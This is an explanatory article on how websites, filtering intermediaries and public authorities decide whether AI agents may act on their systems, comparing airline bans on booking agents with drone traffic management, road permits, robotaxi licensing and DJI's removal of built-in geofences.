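# Environment-side gatekeeping for autonomous AI agents

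## What it means for a website to authorise an AI agent

In environment-side gatekeeping, whoever controls access to a system decides whether an AI agent may act there, and on what terms. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions such as browsing, buying or running code. The system may be a website, an API (an interface through which other programs use a service) or other digital infrastructure. Gatekeeping takes place at the system the agent tries to enter and requires no change to the agent.

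Websites have filtered automated visitors for decades, but agents make this harder because of what they can do once inside. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point to two differences from earlier software. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent also acts on third parties, such as a flight-booking website. It can also work from a vague instruction, while a conventional program needs exact ones. A sentence typed into one company's product can therefore lead to a purchase on another company's system. According to Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), some companies, including Amazon and Delta Air Lines, were turning agents away by October 2026.

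### One flight booking and the parties to it

Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES* describes an early purchase of this kind. A reporter picked a flight and asked the assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, to book it on the Southwest Airlines website. The purchase involved three parties. The user is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here the reporter. The agent operator is the company or person that runs an agent or offers it as a service, here Perplexity. The site operator is whoever runs the website, API or other digital system that the agent tries to use, here Southwest.

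The reporter had already logged in to Southwest's site through Comet. The agent chose the fare class, filled in the reporter's personal details and selected the flight. Then it stopped, as instructed, so that the reporter could check the booking. Once the reporter approved, the agent paid with the credit card stored in the reporter's account with Rapid Rewards, Southwest's loyalty scheme. Southwest sent a confirmation email moments later.

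Often a fourth party, a filtering company, inspects incoming requests and drops suspicious ones before they reach the site operator's servers. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by a firm that sells web-scraping tools, found that 76 of 100 airline sites had a web application firewall, which checks each request against rules for known attacks, and 24 had tools aimed specifically at bots. A filter can block an agent even if nobody at the airline has thought about agents. According to Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, one cause of blocking is that filters misclassify agents as scrapers, which are programs that copy a site's content in bulk.

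The chain can be longer than this. Comet booked flights through the online travel agency Expedia by default, so the agent entered Expedia's site and the airline received a booking from a travel agency.

Where the agent runs also affects what the site operator can learn about the user. Comet is a browser on the user's own computer, so its requests reach the airline over the same connection and with the same login as the user's own clicks. Newer products such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots typically run on a cloud computer managed by the agent operator, so the airline receives requests from that computer and gets no direct information about the traveller. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, treats such agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site.

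The agent is not one of the parties. AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, so any duty or blame must fall on a person or a company. Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, took a similar view of hacking law in an August 2026 ruling. The court held that a person, not the agentic tool, does the "accessing", though it can be hard to say which person.

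For a website to authorise an agent, someone on the website's side must decide that this agent, or agents of this kind, may do a particular thing there. In the Southwest booking, the reporter gave permission twice, once with the instruction and once at the pause. Perplexity gave permission in a looser sense by building an assistant that can buy things. Nothing in the reporter's account suggests that Southwest gave or refused permission. The airline had a logged-in customer and a valid card, and the sale went through.

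### Gates at the site and safeguards in the agent

Agent-side safeguards are limits built into an agent or imposed by its developer or operator. For example, at the time of the Travel Weekly article, ChatGPT's agent could search for and book flights, but it handed control back to the user for sensitive steps such as payment. OpenAI chose that limit, and it applied without any action by the airlines.

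Chan and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, calling measures that change the agent "system-level interventions" and measures outside it "agent infrastructure". In their road-safety analogy, driver training belongs to the first category, and traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras belong to the second. Agent infrastructure is broader than gatekeeping because it also includes protocols for communication between agents and methods for undoing an agent's mistakes, neither of which restricts access. The closest thing to a gate is an "agent channel", a separate entrance for agent traffic. If malicious text began to spread from agent to agent, a site operator could close that entrance and leave the one for people open.

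An airline that relies on agent-side safeguards has to trust the agent's operator that they exist and work. An airline with its own gate depends less on that trust, but its gate covers only its own site, and an agent turned away there can try another. The two approaches can also support each other. Chan and colleagues suggest using certificates to warn others against dealing with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without encryption. A site operator could then require those safeguards for entry.

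A site operator can do more than admit or refuse an AI agent. It can open some pages and close others, allow reading but not buying, limit the rate of requests, or charge a fee. For example, according to Southern (2026) in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, United Airlines' updated terms allow search engines to index its public pages, require written permission for AI agents, and prohibit anyone from using its data to ground an AI system's answers.

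### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Identification is a claim about who or what is making a request. Authentication is checking that the claim is true, usually by cryptography. Authorisation is a decision that an identified party may take a specified action within specified limits. The three are easy to confuse because a single login usually seems to do all of them.

When somebody lends out a password, a login can succeed without establishing who is using the account or what they have permission to do. Suppose a traveller named Maria gives her airline password to a colleague and asks him to book her a seat for less than $400. He types her username, which amounts to a false claim to be Maria, but the check succeeds because the password is correct. The airline has established only that the person at the keyboard knows Maria's password, yet it treats this as proof that he is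 Maria. Her account can buy any ticket on sale, so nothing on the site would stop him from booking first class for $4,000.

Maria's arrangement is an example of delegation, in which a user grants part of their own authority to someone or something else, such as an AI agent. The authority she granted stopped at $400, but the airline has no record of that limit. The colleague has Maria's permission, but the airline has never agreed to deal with him. The airline can't tell either of these things from the login.

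On 11 November 2026, United announced that it would block third-party AI agents from booking tickets for customers. Booking a flight requires access to the customer's personal information and payment credentials, as CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) explains. United warned that sharing account credentials with such agents could expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases or account changes, according to a statement quoted in Vasile's *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (2026). The statement called the agents "unauthorized", a word that can apply even to an agent with a valid login and the customer's full consent, because United has not agreed to its access.

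A website can also authenticate a visitor and still refuse it access. If Meta gave Muse a signature that nobody could forge, United would know for certain that a request came from Muse, and could refuse it for that reason. A website can also authorise visitors without identifying them, as when a public web page lets anyone look up a fare, but only if the same rule applies to everybody. A rule that treats search engines and agents differently, as United's terms do, requires some way to tell them apart.

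### Three kinds of gatekeeper

Public authorities run the best-known permission systems for vehicles. A road authority registers cars and licenses drivers. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the conditions for flying in US airspace, including those for drone traffic management, in which operators share their flight plans through digital services before take-off. Such authorities manage shared spaces under statutory powers, which they are supposed to use for the benefit of everyone who travels there or lives nearby.

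United is a different sort of gatekeeper because it manages its own property. It can consider its own costs and customers, and it need not make the same decision as its competitors. In autumn 2026, for example, Amazon blocked Muse while Walmart let it shop. A government department that runs an online tax service is also an owner in some respects, but public law usually limits whom it can turn away.

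Some intermediaries filter traffic for many site owners at once, and Cloudflare is the most relevant example. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, and describes tools that let owners see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) extends that offer to personal agents such as Muse. Formally, the owner still decides. But Cloudflare also runs a "verified bots" programme, and Lee's *The age of agents* describes the company vetting bots that are open about who they are and what they do. Owners who admit every bot on that list hand part of the decision to Cloudflare, and an error or bias in the list would affect all of their sites.

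These gatekeepers answer to different people: a public authority to legislators and courts, a website owner mostly to its customers and shareholders, and an intermediary to the owners who pay it. If an intermediary blocks a traveller's agent from an airline's website, the traveller may have no dealings with that intermediary.

### The argument for gatekeeping

The case for having site operators decide which agents may enter rests on four premises.

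1. Site operators bear harm from agents and can stop it at the point of entry.
2. Site operators can identify agents and hold them to terms.
3. Site operators are entitled to refuse agents.
4. Site operators would use that power mainly to prevent harm.

The conclusion is that site operators should authorise agents as the managers of airspace and roads authorise vehicles.

Premise 1 makes two independent claims. The first is about who bears the harm from agents. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a Cloudflare position paper that lists 14 problems agents create for websites, including disputed purchases, abused passwords and articles read without anyone seeing an advertisement. Cloudflare attributes much of the trouble to agents' lack of human limits. They run around the clock and in parallel without tiring, while websites planned their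 capacity and revenue around human visitors. Cloudflare sells the controls it recommends, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. The second claim is that a website's entrance is a good place to intervene. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that an agent does its damage through its interactions, so restricting the interactions restricts the damage.

Whether premise 2 is true depends a good deal on whether the agents are cooperative. An agent is cooperative if its operator is willing to identify it and follow posted rules, and non-cooperative otherwise. In its paper, as Rijo describes it, Cloudflare calls for standards that would let an agent prove who it is and whom it works for, so that a site could hold both the user and the agent operator to account. Cloudflare thinks the operator needs separate treatment "because an Agent can do what no User could." Such standards depend on operators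 being willing to comply. For the premise to hold for non-cooperative agents too, sites would also need a way either to recognise those agents or to block everything that fails to identify itself without also blocking people.

The entitlement in premise 3 depends partly on the law, which Amazon has tested in court against Perplexity, and partly on what is fair to users who have chosen to act through software. Premise 1 does not establish this entitlement. A shop may lose money on customers who compare prices and still have no right to tell them whom to bring along. Entitlement alone also does not establish the conclusion, since there are many rights that people would do better not to exercise.

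Premise 4 predicts that site operators generally will use the power mainly to prevent harm. United cited safety and security in its announcement, including the risk that agents could break federal rules, such as the requirement that passengers confirm in person that their bags contain nothing prohibited. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) quotes Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst who offered a commercial explanation instead. He said United does not want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers, and wants to avoid paying for a surge of automated flight searches. Both explanations could be true, and the premise can hold even if some operators have other motives.

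The conclusion goes beyond the premises in specifying what kind of authorisation site operators should adopt. A car has a plate traceable to a registered keeper, and its driver holds a licence that the authority can take away. Similarly, an agent would carry an identifier traceable to its operator or user, the site operator would grant it permission for stated actions, and a breach would end the permission. This assumes that a practice public authorities developed for shared physical spaces will carry over to owners and intermediaries who control access to private systems. That assumption is not among the four premises, but the argument depends on it as much as on any of them.

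## How airspace and road managers grant permission

The argument for gatekeeping uses drones and road vehicles as its model. Nearly all car trips and many drone flights happen without individual approval. Authorities approve individual trips mainly where vehicles might collide or damage the road.

Unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM) is a set of shared digital services that drone operators use to plan flights, obtain approval and track what happens in the air. *UTM ConOps v2* (2022), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that UTM exists because air traffic controllers do not provide services to drones below 400 feet. Under the FAA's design, drone operators must keep their aircraft apart themselves.

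The European Union has put a related design, called U-space, into law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), which has applied since January 2023, covers airspace that a member state designates as U-space. Drones may fly there only with the support of certain digital services, with exceptions for some very light drones and for model aircraft clubs.

### Registration and Remote ID

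Before any flight, the authorities need a record of who is responsible for the drone. In the EU, a member state gives the operator a registration number, and the drone has its own serial number. Riskier flights also require an authorisation or certificate from the national authority.

Remote ID is a broadcast of a drone's identity and position during flight. US rules require most drones to have it, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026). The drone, or a module attached to it, sends the message by short-range radio, usually Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a nearby phone can pick it up. The message contains a serial number or a temporary session number, the drone's position, height and speed, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. It doesn't include a name, but the FAA can match the number to its registration records.

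U-space does the same job over a network. Throughout the flight, a service provider receives the drone's identity and position, which it can pass to air traffic controllers, other providers and the authorities. The public gets only the data that EU and national rules treat as public.

In the terms used for websites, Remote ID is little more than identification. The US rule doesn't require a cryptographic signature on the message, so a receiver can't be sure that it is true. The message also doesn't grant permission. A drone can broadcast a correct Remote ID signal from a place where it has no right to be, and the signal then mainly helps the police find the pilot. Some drones don't broadcast at all, which is an enforcement problem.

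### A flight plan as a block of space and time

The FAA's design requires drone operators flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) to share their flight plans, because they have to rely on data to avoid other aircraft. Sharing is voluntary for pilots who keep their drones in view, since they can see the drone and steer it away.

The plan describes a block of airspace with sides, a floor and a ceiling, and the times when the drone will enter and leave it. The FAA calls this a four-dimensional volume. A long flight can consist of several blocks in a row. In the FAA's definition, which the trade news site Unmanned Airspace reproduces, the exit time for one block can be the entry time for the next.

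Operators file blocks of airspace rather than lines because no drone follows a line exactly. Wind pushes it sideways, and its estimate of its position is slightly wrong. A large block leaves room for these errors, but it also keeps other drones out of more airspace for longer. The FAA therefore favours dividing a long flight into segments, so that each part of the airspace is closed only while the drone is likely to be in it.

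A request under the EU regulation must give the provider the drone's planned path in space and time, its serial number and the operator's registration number, which shows who is responsible. It must also state the type of flight, how long the drone can stay in the air, how it will stay connected and what it will do if the control link fails.

### Two drones in one corridor

Strategic deconfliction means comparing flight plans before take-off so that no two drones are due in the same space at the same time. For example, if one operator requests a corridor from 10:00 to 10:12 and another requests it at the same height from 10:08 to 10:20, their plans conflict between 10:08 and 10:12.

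Two blocks conflict only if they overlap on the map, in height and in time. These two overlap on the map and in height because the operators asked for the same corridor at the same height. Flights overlap in time if each starts before the other ends. A runs from 10:00 to 10:12 and B from 10:08 to 10:20, so they overlap from the later start, 10:08, to the earlier end, 10:12. For those four minutes, both drones would have a claim to the whole corridor.

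Under the EU regulation, when two planned flights conflict, the provider accepts the one whose request was filed first. If flight A's request came in on Monday and flight B's on Tuesday, the provider accepts A and rejects B. If B's request had come in first, the provider would have rejected A, even though A flies earlier. Special operations, such as police and medical flights, take priority over ordinary ones regardless of who filed first.

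A provider that cannot grant a request may propose an alternative. The simplest is a delay. B could have the corridor from 10:12 to 10:24, or from 10:14 if the provider wants a margin in case A runs late. B could also fly at the original time in a layer of air above or below A.

Smaller blocks might remove the conflict. Suppose the corridor runs 6 kilometres from west to east and both drones fly at 30 kilometres an hour, so each takes 12 minutes to cross it. The operators divide the corridor into three 2-kilometre segments, which take four minutes each. Drone A flies east. The table shows when each drone would occupy each segment.

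| Segment | Drone A, flying east | Drone B, if flying east | Drone B, if flying west |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 10:00–10:04 | 10:08–10:12 | 10:16–10:20 |
| Middle | 10:04–10:08 | 10:12–10:16 | 10:12–10:16 |
| East | 10:08–10:12 | 10:16–10:20 | 10:08–10:12 |

If B also flies east, it stays 4 kilometres behind A, so the two drones are never in the same segment at the same time and both can fly as planned. If B flies west, both drones are in the eastern segment from 10:08 to 10:12 and would meet head-on at 10:10, so B has to wait or change height. The harmless overlap and the collision look the same in the original filing because it lists the whole corridor as one block.

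The two operators may use different service providers, which don't start out with each other's plans. The EU regulation requires providers to exchange information and to have arrangements for resolving such conflicts. Operators in the US have been using F3548-21, a standard from ASTM International that relies on a shared index. The index records which provider holds a plan in which area, but not the plan itself. B's provider looks up the corridor, finds that A's provider has a plan there, and fetches the details directly from it. The index accepts B's entry only if B's provider can show that it holds the current version of every relevant plan. This prevents two providers from unknowingly approving conflicting flights at the same moment.

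Wing, a drone delivery company with a commercial interest in wider approval, is among those that consider the method proven. In Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, Wing's Reinaldo Negron points out that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory independently validated the safety case and that the FAA cites this validation in its proposed rule. However, the method compares only the plans that operators file, so it cannot detect a drone whose operator files nothing.

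### From approval to changes in flight

When a U-space provider accepts a flight request, it issues a unique authorisation number and a set of deviation thresholds, which limit how far the drone may stray from its plan. When the drone is ready, the operator must still ask the provider to activate the authorisation, and may take off only after the provider confirms. The approval may be days old by then, and activation gives the provider a last chance to act on any changes since.

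Conformance monitoring means checking during an operation that it stays within what the authority or provider approved. Suppose A meets a headwind and is still in the corridor at 10:13. If the delay exceeds A's threshold, the monitoring service alerts A's operator. The provider must also alert nearby drone operators, which could include B's, as well as other providers and air traffic control. B's operator can then hold B back. Under EU law, each member state decides whether to require conformance monitoring in a given U-space airspace. Network identification, information about restricted zones, flight authorisation and traffic information are compulsory in every U-space airspace.

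Permission can also change while the drone is in the air. Providers must keep checking existing authorisations against new restrictions and information about crewed aircraft, especially any in an emergency. If a helicopter in distress enters the area at 10:05, the provider can alter or withdraw A's authorisation, and A's operator has to comply. The regulation requires the operator to have contingency procedures for such cases. It does not let the provider take control of the drone, so withdrawal works only if the message arrives and the operator acts on it.

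The US design includes a similar tool, the volume reservation. When police or rescue crews need a block of low airspace, a qualified service supplier sends the block's boundaries and times over the network to the affected operators. Reservations usually last for hours.

### Automatic approval near airports

Since 2018, the US has used an automated system, the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), to handle requests to fly small drones in controlled airspace near airports. LAANC covered about 600 airports when the FAA drew up its UTM design.

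The FAA divides the airspace around each airport into a grid and gives each cell a ceiling, below which it may approve drones without reviewing each flight. An operator submits a request through an FAA-qualified private company, whose software compares the requested height with the ceiling. If the ceiling is 200 feet, a request for 150 feet is approved almost at once, while a request for 250 feet needs a decision by air traffic staff. Permission typically lasts less than 24 hours.

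LAANC is fast because officials made the difficult judgements when they drew the map, so the software only has to compare two numbers. It checks each request against the map but not against other requests, so two drones can receive permission for the same cell at the same time. Their pilots are expected to keep the drones in sight and away from each other.

### Who holds authority and who supplies services

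The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, publishes a non-binding framework meant to keep national UTM systems compatible. Under its core principles, the regulator remains responsible for oversight no matter who provides the services, and any aircraft that can meet the conditions for an airspace should have fair access to it.

Both the US and EU designs follow this division. The FAA decides where drones may fly and under what restrictions, and can obtain data on operations when needed. Service suppliers carry messages, compare plans and keep records. Drone operators are responsible for each flight, including keeping clear of other aircraft. The FAA must qualify suppliers of services that operators are legally required to use, but not suppliers of optional services that play no part in compliance.

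An EU provider accepts or rejects each flight, but its discretion is narrow. The regulation requires it to check that the request is complete, that the path respects airspace restrictions and that no other authorised flight is in the way. These checks don't cover the flight's commercial purpose or whether the applicant competes with the provider. Providers must also handle air traffic data without discriminating between senders.

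Providers must themselves be certified to operate. A provider has to show that its service is safe and secure, that it has enough capital, and that it can cover its liabilities. It must also have a business plan for at least 12 months of continuous service and keep operational records for at least 30 days. The authority can attach conditions to the certificate, suspend it or revoke it. A member state may designate U-space airspace for reasons of safety, security, privacy or the environment, but must support the decision with a risk assessment.

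The EU regulation lets a drone operator act as its own provider, and then treats it as a provider for all purposes, including certification. The FAA's design has the same option. One company can therefore file a flight plan and also run the software that checks it for conflicts. Such a company has a reason to favour its own flights, but the common rules limit how far it could do so, since it must still share its plans and respect those that others filed first. It also cannot redraw the airspace or exempt itself from the restrictions there.

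### The proposed US rules for longer flights

In the US, drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) have depended on "a web of waivers and exemptions", according to *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025) by the NBAA, a business aviation trade association. In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing this case-by-case approach with two new sets of regulations, Part 108 for the flights and Part 146 for the companies that supply data services to them.

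Part 108 would create two kinds of standing approval, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Lower-risk operations with a limited fleet would need a permit, which the FAA could issue promptly. Operations with larger, heavier or faster aircraft, or bigger fleets, would need a certificate. The FAA would review these proposed operations thoroughly, and the operator would need a training programme and a formal safety management system.

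Every operator would also need approval for the area where it intends to fly. The application would give the area's boundaries, the approximate number of flights a day, and the places for take-off, landing and loading. The FAA would approve an area and a general pattern of flying, and data services would deal with conflicts between individual flights. Supervision would rely heavily on records and reports. Operators would log the path and purpose of each flight, and would report malfunctions that sent a drone into an unauthorised area, failures of a data service, and security breaches that caused them to lose control of a drone.

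Part 146 would cover "automated data service providers", which perform strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring. The FAA would certify and regulate them as air agencies, a category that includes flight schools, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Operators could provide these services for themselves if they showed that they complied with Part 146. Congress had already directed the FAA to set up procedures for approving outside suppliers, according to the agency's privacy assessment of the proposal (FAA, 2025).

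One disputed provision of the proposal would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft to yield to a drone if the aircraft does not broadcast its position electronically. Exceptions would apply near airports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots at low altitude have traditionally avoided each other by looking out of the window. Where the provision applies, they would have to broadcast their position to keep the right of way over drones. The FAA asked for further comments on the issue in January 2026, when it reopened consultation on *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*.

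The FAA sent its final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026. The rule's contents were not public at that point (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version may differ from the proposal, including on who may supply services and who must yield.

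### General access and permits on the road

A licensed driver in a registered, insured car can use almost any public road at any time without asking or telling anyone. The authorities check the driver and the vehicle in advance but play no part in planning the journey. Drivers avoid each other as they drive, with the help of traffic lights, lane markings and rules about who goes first. Road authorities don't need to compare drivers' routes, because drivers can see each other and stop.

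This general access ends when a vehicle is large or heavy enough to damage the road. In most of Australia, the Heavy Vehicle National Law governs trucks that exceed the standard size and weight limits. Some may travel under a notice, which allows a whole class of vehicle on listed roads. Others need a permit, which covers particular vehicles on a particular route. The National Heavy Vehicle Regulator issues the permit, but first needs consent from the manager of each road on the route. The manager is usually a state agency for main roads and the local council for local roads.

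A company may want to move a large crane through three council areas. If the second council doubts that one of its bridges can take the weight, it can refuse consent for its own roads, and the crane will need another route. Of the authorities described here, the council is most like a site operator, because it looks after specific infrastructure, would bear the cost of damage to it and decides whether a specific visitor may use it.

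Unlike a private owner, the council may legally refuse only if the vehicle is likely to damage the road, harm the community through effects such as noise or congestion, or endanger the public. Even then, it has to consider whether conditions would deal with the problem well enough, such as letting the crane cross the bridge only at walking pace or only at night. It must explain a refusal in writing and ordinarily has 28 days to decide, which is tolerable for a crane but too long for a delivery drone.

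Some consents depend on telematics, equipment in the truck that records and transmits its position. New South Wales, for example, has required it for certain trucks carrying more than the usual weight. In Australia's Intelligent Access Program, a certified private company tracked each enrolled truck and compared its movements with the routes, times and speeds allowed. If the truck broke a condition, the company sent the authorities a non-compliance report. Later schemes also give road managers more general data about how heavy vehicles use their roads.

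Telematics monitors compliance by trucks much as conformance monitoring does for aircraft, with the work similarly divided between a public authority and a certified private company. It can lead an authority to allow more access, because a council that can check whether heavy trucks avoid its weak bridge has less reason to keep them off all its roads. But a non-compliance report does not stop a truck, which may already have crossed the bridge by the time anyone reads the report.

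### Permission for vehicles that drive themselves

Self-driving vehicles may have no human driver to license, so the law must decide who holds the licence instead. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally in their intended places and circumstances. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation when a vehicle no longer meets the standard.

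The Act treats passenger services separately. A company can apply to the national government for a permit to run robotaxis. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, the government also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Local authorities can therefore veto these services in their area, but they have no similar veto over privately owned self-driving cars passing through.

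In California, two state agencies license robotaxis, and cities have no licensing role. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected, partly because the cars had obstructed firefighters. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them.

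San Francisco's officials had seen the problems on their own streets, but only the state could act on them. One advantage is that a company deals with two agencies instead of hundreds of cities with different rules. The city has more control over property it runs. San Francisco International Airport, which the city owns, required Waymo to get a separate permit before serving the airport and let the company begin in stages from 2025.

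### Standing licences and permission for each operation

A standing licence lets its holder carry out a kind of activity repeatedly until the licence expires or the authority withdraws it. A driving licence is one example, and a Part 108 permit would be another. Per-operation permission covers a single occasion, such as a U-space flight between 10:00 and 10:12. Some permits fall between the two, such as an Australian truck permit, which can cover many trips over several months but only on one route.

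A standing licence depends on whether the applicant is competent, whether the equipment is safe and who will pay if something goes wrong. These facts change slowly, so one careful examination can cover thousands of trips. Permission for a particular flight depends on what else will be in the air at that time, which nobody can know when the operator registers. U-space therefore requires operators to hold the necessary authorisation and also to request permission before each flight.

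The holder of a standing licence can behave badly until somebody notices, as Cruise's suspension illustrates, so the authority needs a way to trace conduct back to the holder. Permission for each operation can prevent a conflict before it happens, but only if the applicant describes the operation truthfully and carries it out as described. It also requires a separate decision each time. LAANC and U-space can make these decisions at scale because software can compare heights, places and times, whereas an Australian council assessing a bridge needs an engineer and perhaps several weeks.

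An airline could vet an AI agent operator once and admit all of that operator's agents until one caused trouble. Or it could require a separate request for each booking that stated the flight, the fare and the user's spending limit, much as a drone operator states a route and a time. Vetting operators would let the airline know whom to blame if an agent exceeded a traveller's limit, while checking each request would let it refuse the sale, provided that the request stated the limit the traveller had set.

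## Geofences and the problem of enforcing them

An approved flight plan describes where a drone may fly, but it can't keep the drone there. One way to do that is a geofence, a boundary defined in software that a vehicle should not cross. A geofence is a shape on a map, often with a floor, a ceiling and a period when it applies.

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study by a university alliance, reproduces a restriction that could serve as a geofence. On 24 July 2024, the FAA closed airspace over Indianapolis for a VIP visit. One closed area was a circle 5 nautical miles in radius, from the ground up to 4,999 feet, between 11:45 and 14:15. A computer can use these limits to work out whether a drone is inside it. The response to a drone inside the area depends on the type of geofence.

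### Warnings, built-in limits and interception

Some geofences only warn the pilot. An app shows the restricted area and gives an alert when the drone is near it, and the pilot decides whether to continue.

Other geofences are limits that the vehicle enforces on itself. The drone maker DJI used this kind in the US until 2025. As Fortune (2015) described it, the drone used GPS to compare its location with a map of no-fly zones and would not enter a restricted one. Users with verified accounts could unlock some of these zones, because some flights there are legitimate.

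The word can also refer to a system in which equipment around a site detects an intruding drone and security staff intercept it. The FAA's Indianapolis notice warned that federal agencies could seize or destroy any drone they considered a credible threat. During the 2026 World Cup, federal agencies reported dozens of seizures and other interventions at sites in the US and Mexico (Ryan, 2026, *World Cup Drone Violations Draw Federal Response*). New York police alone had seized 97 drones by early July (*NYPD Seizes Nearly 100 Drones During World Cup Security Push*, 2026).

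Interception is the closest of these to environment-side gatekeeping because it can work even if the drone's maker and pilot do not cooperate, but it needs equipment and trained people at every protected site. A built-in limit is easier to extend, since one software update can cover a whole country. But it is an agent-side safeguard, even when a public authority draws the boundary, because the manufacturer supplies it and it runs inside the vehicle.

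### DJI's switch from limits to warnings

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of small drones, introduced geofencing voluntarily in 2013, when there were few formal rules for drones. It could extend the geofencing quickly. After one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, the company promised an update within days that would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington (Kedmey, 2015).

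On 13 January 2025 DJI removed the geofencing limits from most of its consumer and professional drones in the US. Its apps replaced the company's own maps with official FAA data, and the former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", according to DJI's announcement. A pilot who approaches one now gets an alert that they can dismiss. The change reached a drone only after its pilot connected the app to the internet and accepted the update. DJI had made the same change in the UK and several EU countries, including France and Germany, a year earlier.

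DJI mainly argued that pilots should have control because regulators hold them responsible for their flights. In a follow-up post, the company added that in more than a decade regulators had never required geofencing and had instead chosen other tools, such as Remote ID broadcasts and LAANC's automatic approvals near airports.

DJI also had practical reasons. A pilot could get LAANC approval almost at once and still have to apply to DJI to unlock the zone and wait for its staff to review the application. That could delay a police or rescue team in an emergency. DJI had also based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map. The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* notes that dropping the reviews would also save DJI some staffing costs.

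These are good reasons to make unlocking faster and correct the map, but weaker reasons to remove the limit for everyone, including people who have never heard of LAANC. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the decision as "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy with a potentially enormous impact", especially among pilots who know less about airspace restrictions, as IDGA reports. DJI's current policy chief, Adam Welsh, told reporters that Remote ID gives authorities the tools to enforce the existing rules, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. But authorities would mostly use those tools after a violation, while a built-in limit can prevent the flight.

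Others suspected a political motive. Moore points out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied any connection, and its earlier changes in Europe support that denial.

### Incursions since the change

ASSURE predicted that the change would probably lead to more flights into restricted airspace. Commercial UAV News quotes a director at DroneShield, which sells counter-drone equipment, making the same prediction. DJI said there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe, but gave no figures in its post.

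The FAA recorded 1,674 drone sightings in 2024, 1,859 in 2025 and 919 in the first half of 2026, according to ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026). Sightings rose 11% in 2025, the first year with warnings only.

This is weak evidence that DJI's decision caused more incursions. Sightings are unconfirmed reports, mostly from pilots, and one report put a drone near Newark at 16,000 feet, forty times the usual legal ceiling. A pilot who glimpses a drone can rarely tell who made it or which software it runs. Incursions were also increasing before the change. Dedrone, another counter-drone company, counted more than 12,600 violations of no-fly zones around US events in 2024, 8% more than in 2023, according to Commercial UAV News. DJI's limits were in force in both years. The sightings figures rule out a very large jump in reports, but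 they can't separate a modest effect of DJI's decision from the growth in drone flying.

### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before DJI's change, one of the company's drones hit a Canadian "Super Scooper" firefighting plane over Los Angeles and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing. The drone's pilot had launched it from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*.

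The plane landed safely but was out of service for four days. California's fire agency said the collision also temporarily grounded all aircraft fighting that fire, Flying reports. The drone's pilot pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. A judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). His lawyer said he had only wanted to see whether a friend's house had survived.

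The FAA had issued temporary flight restrictions around the fires, and DJI's built-in limits still applied in the US. According to PetaPixel's *Drone Pilot Who Flew Into Firefighting Airplane Attempts to Avoid Prison* (2025), the pilot's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed. He pleaded guilty, so no trial tested that claim.

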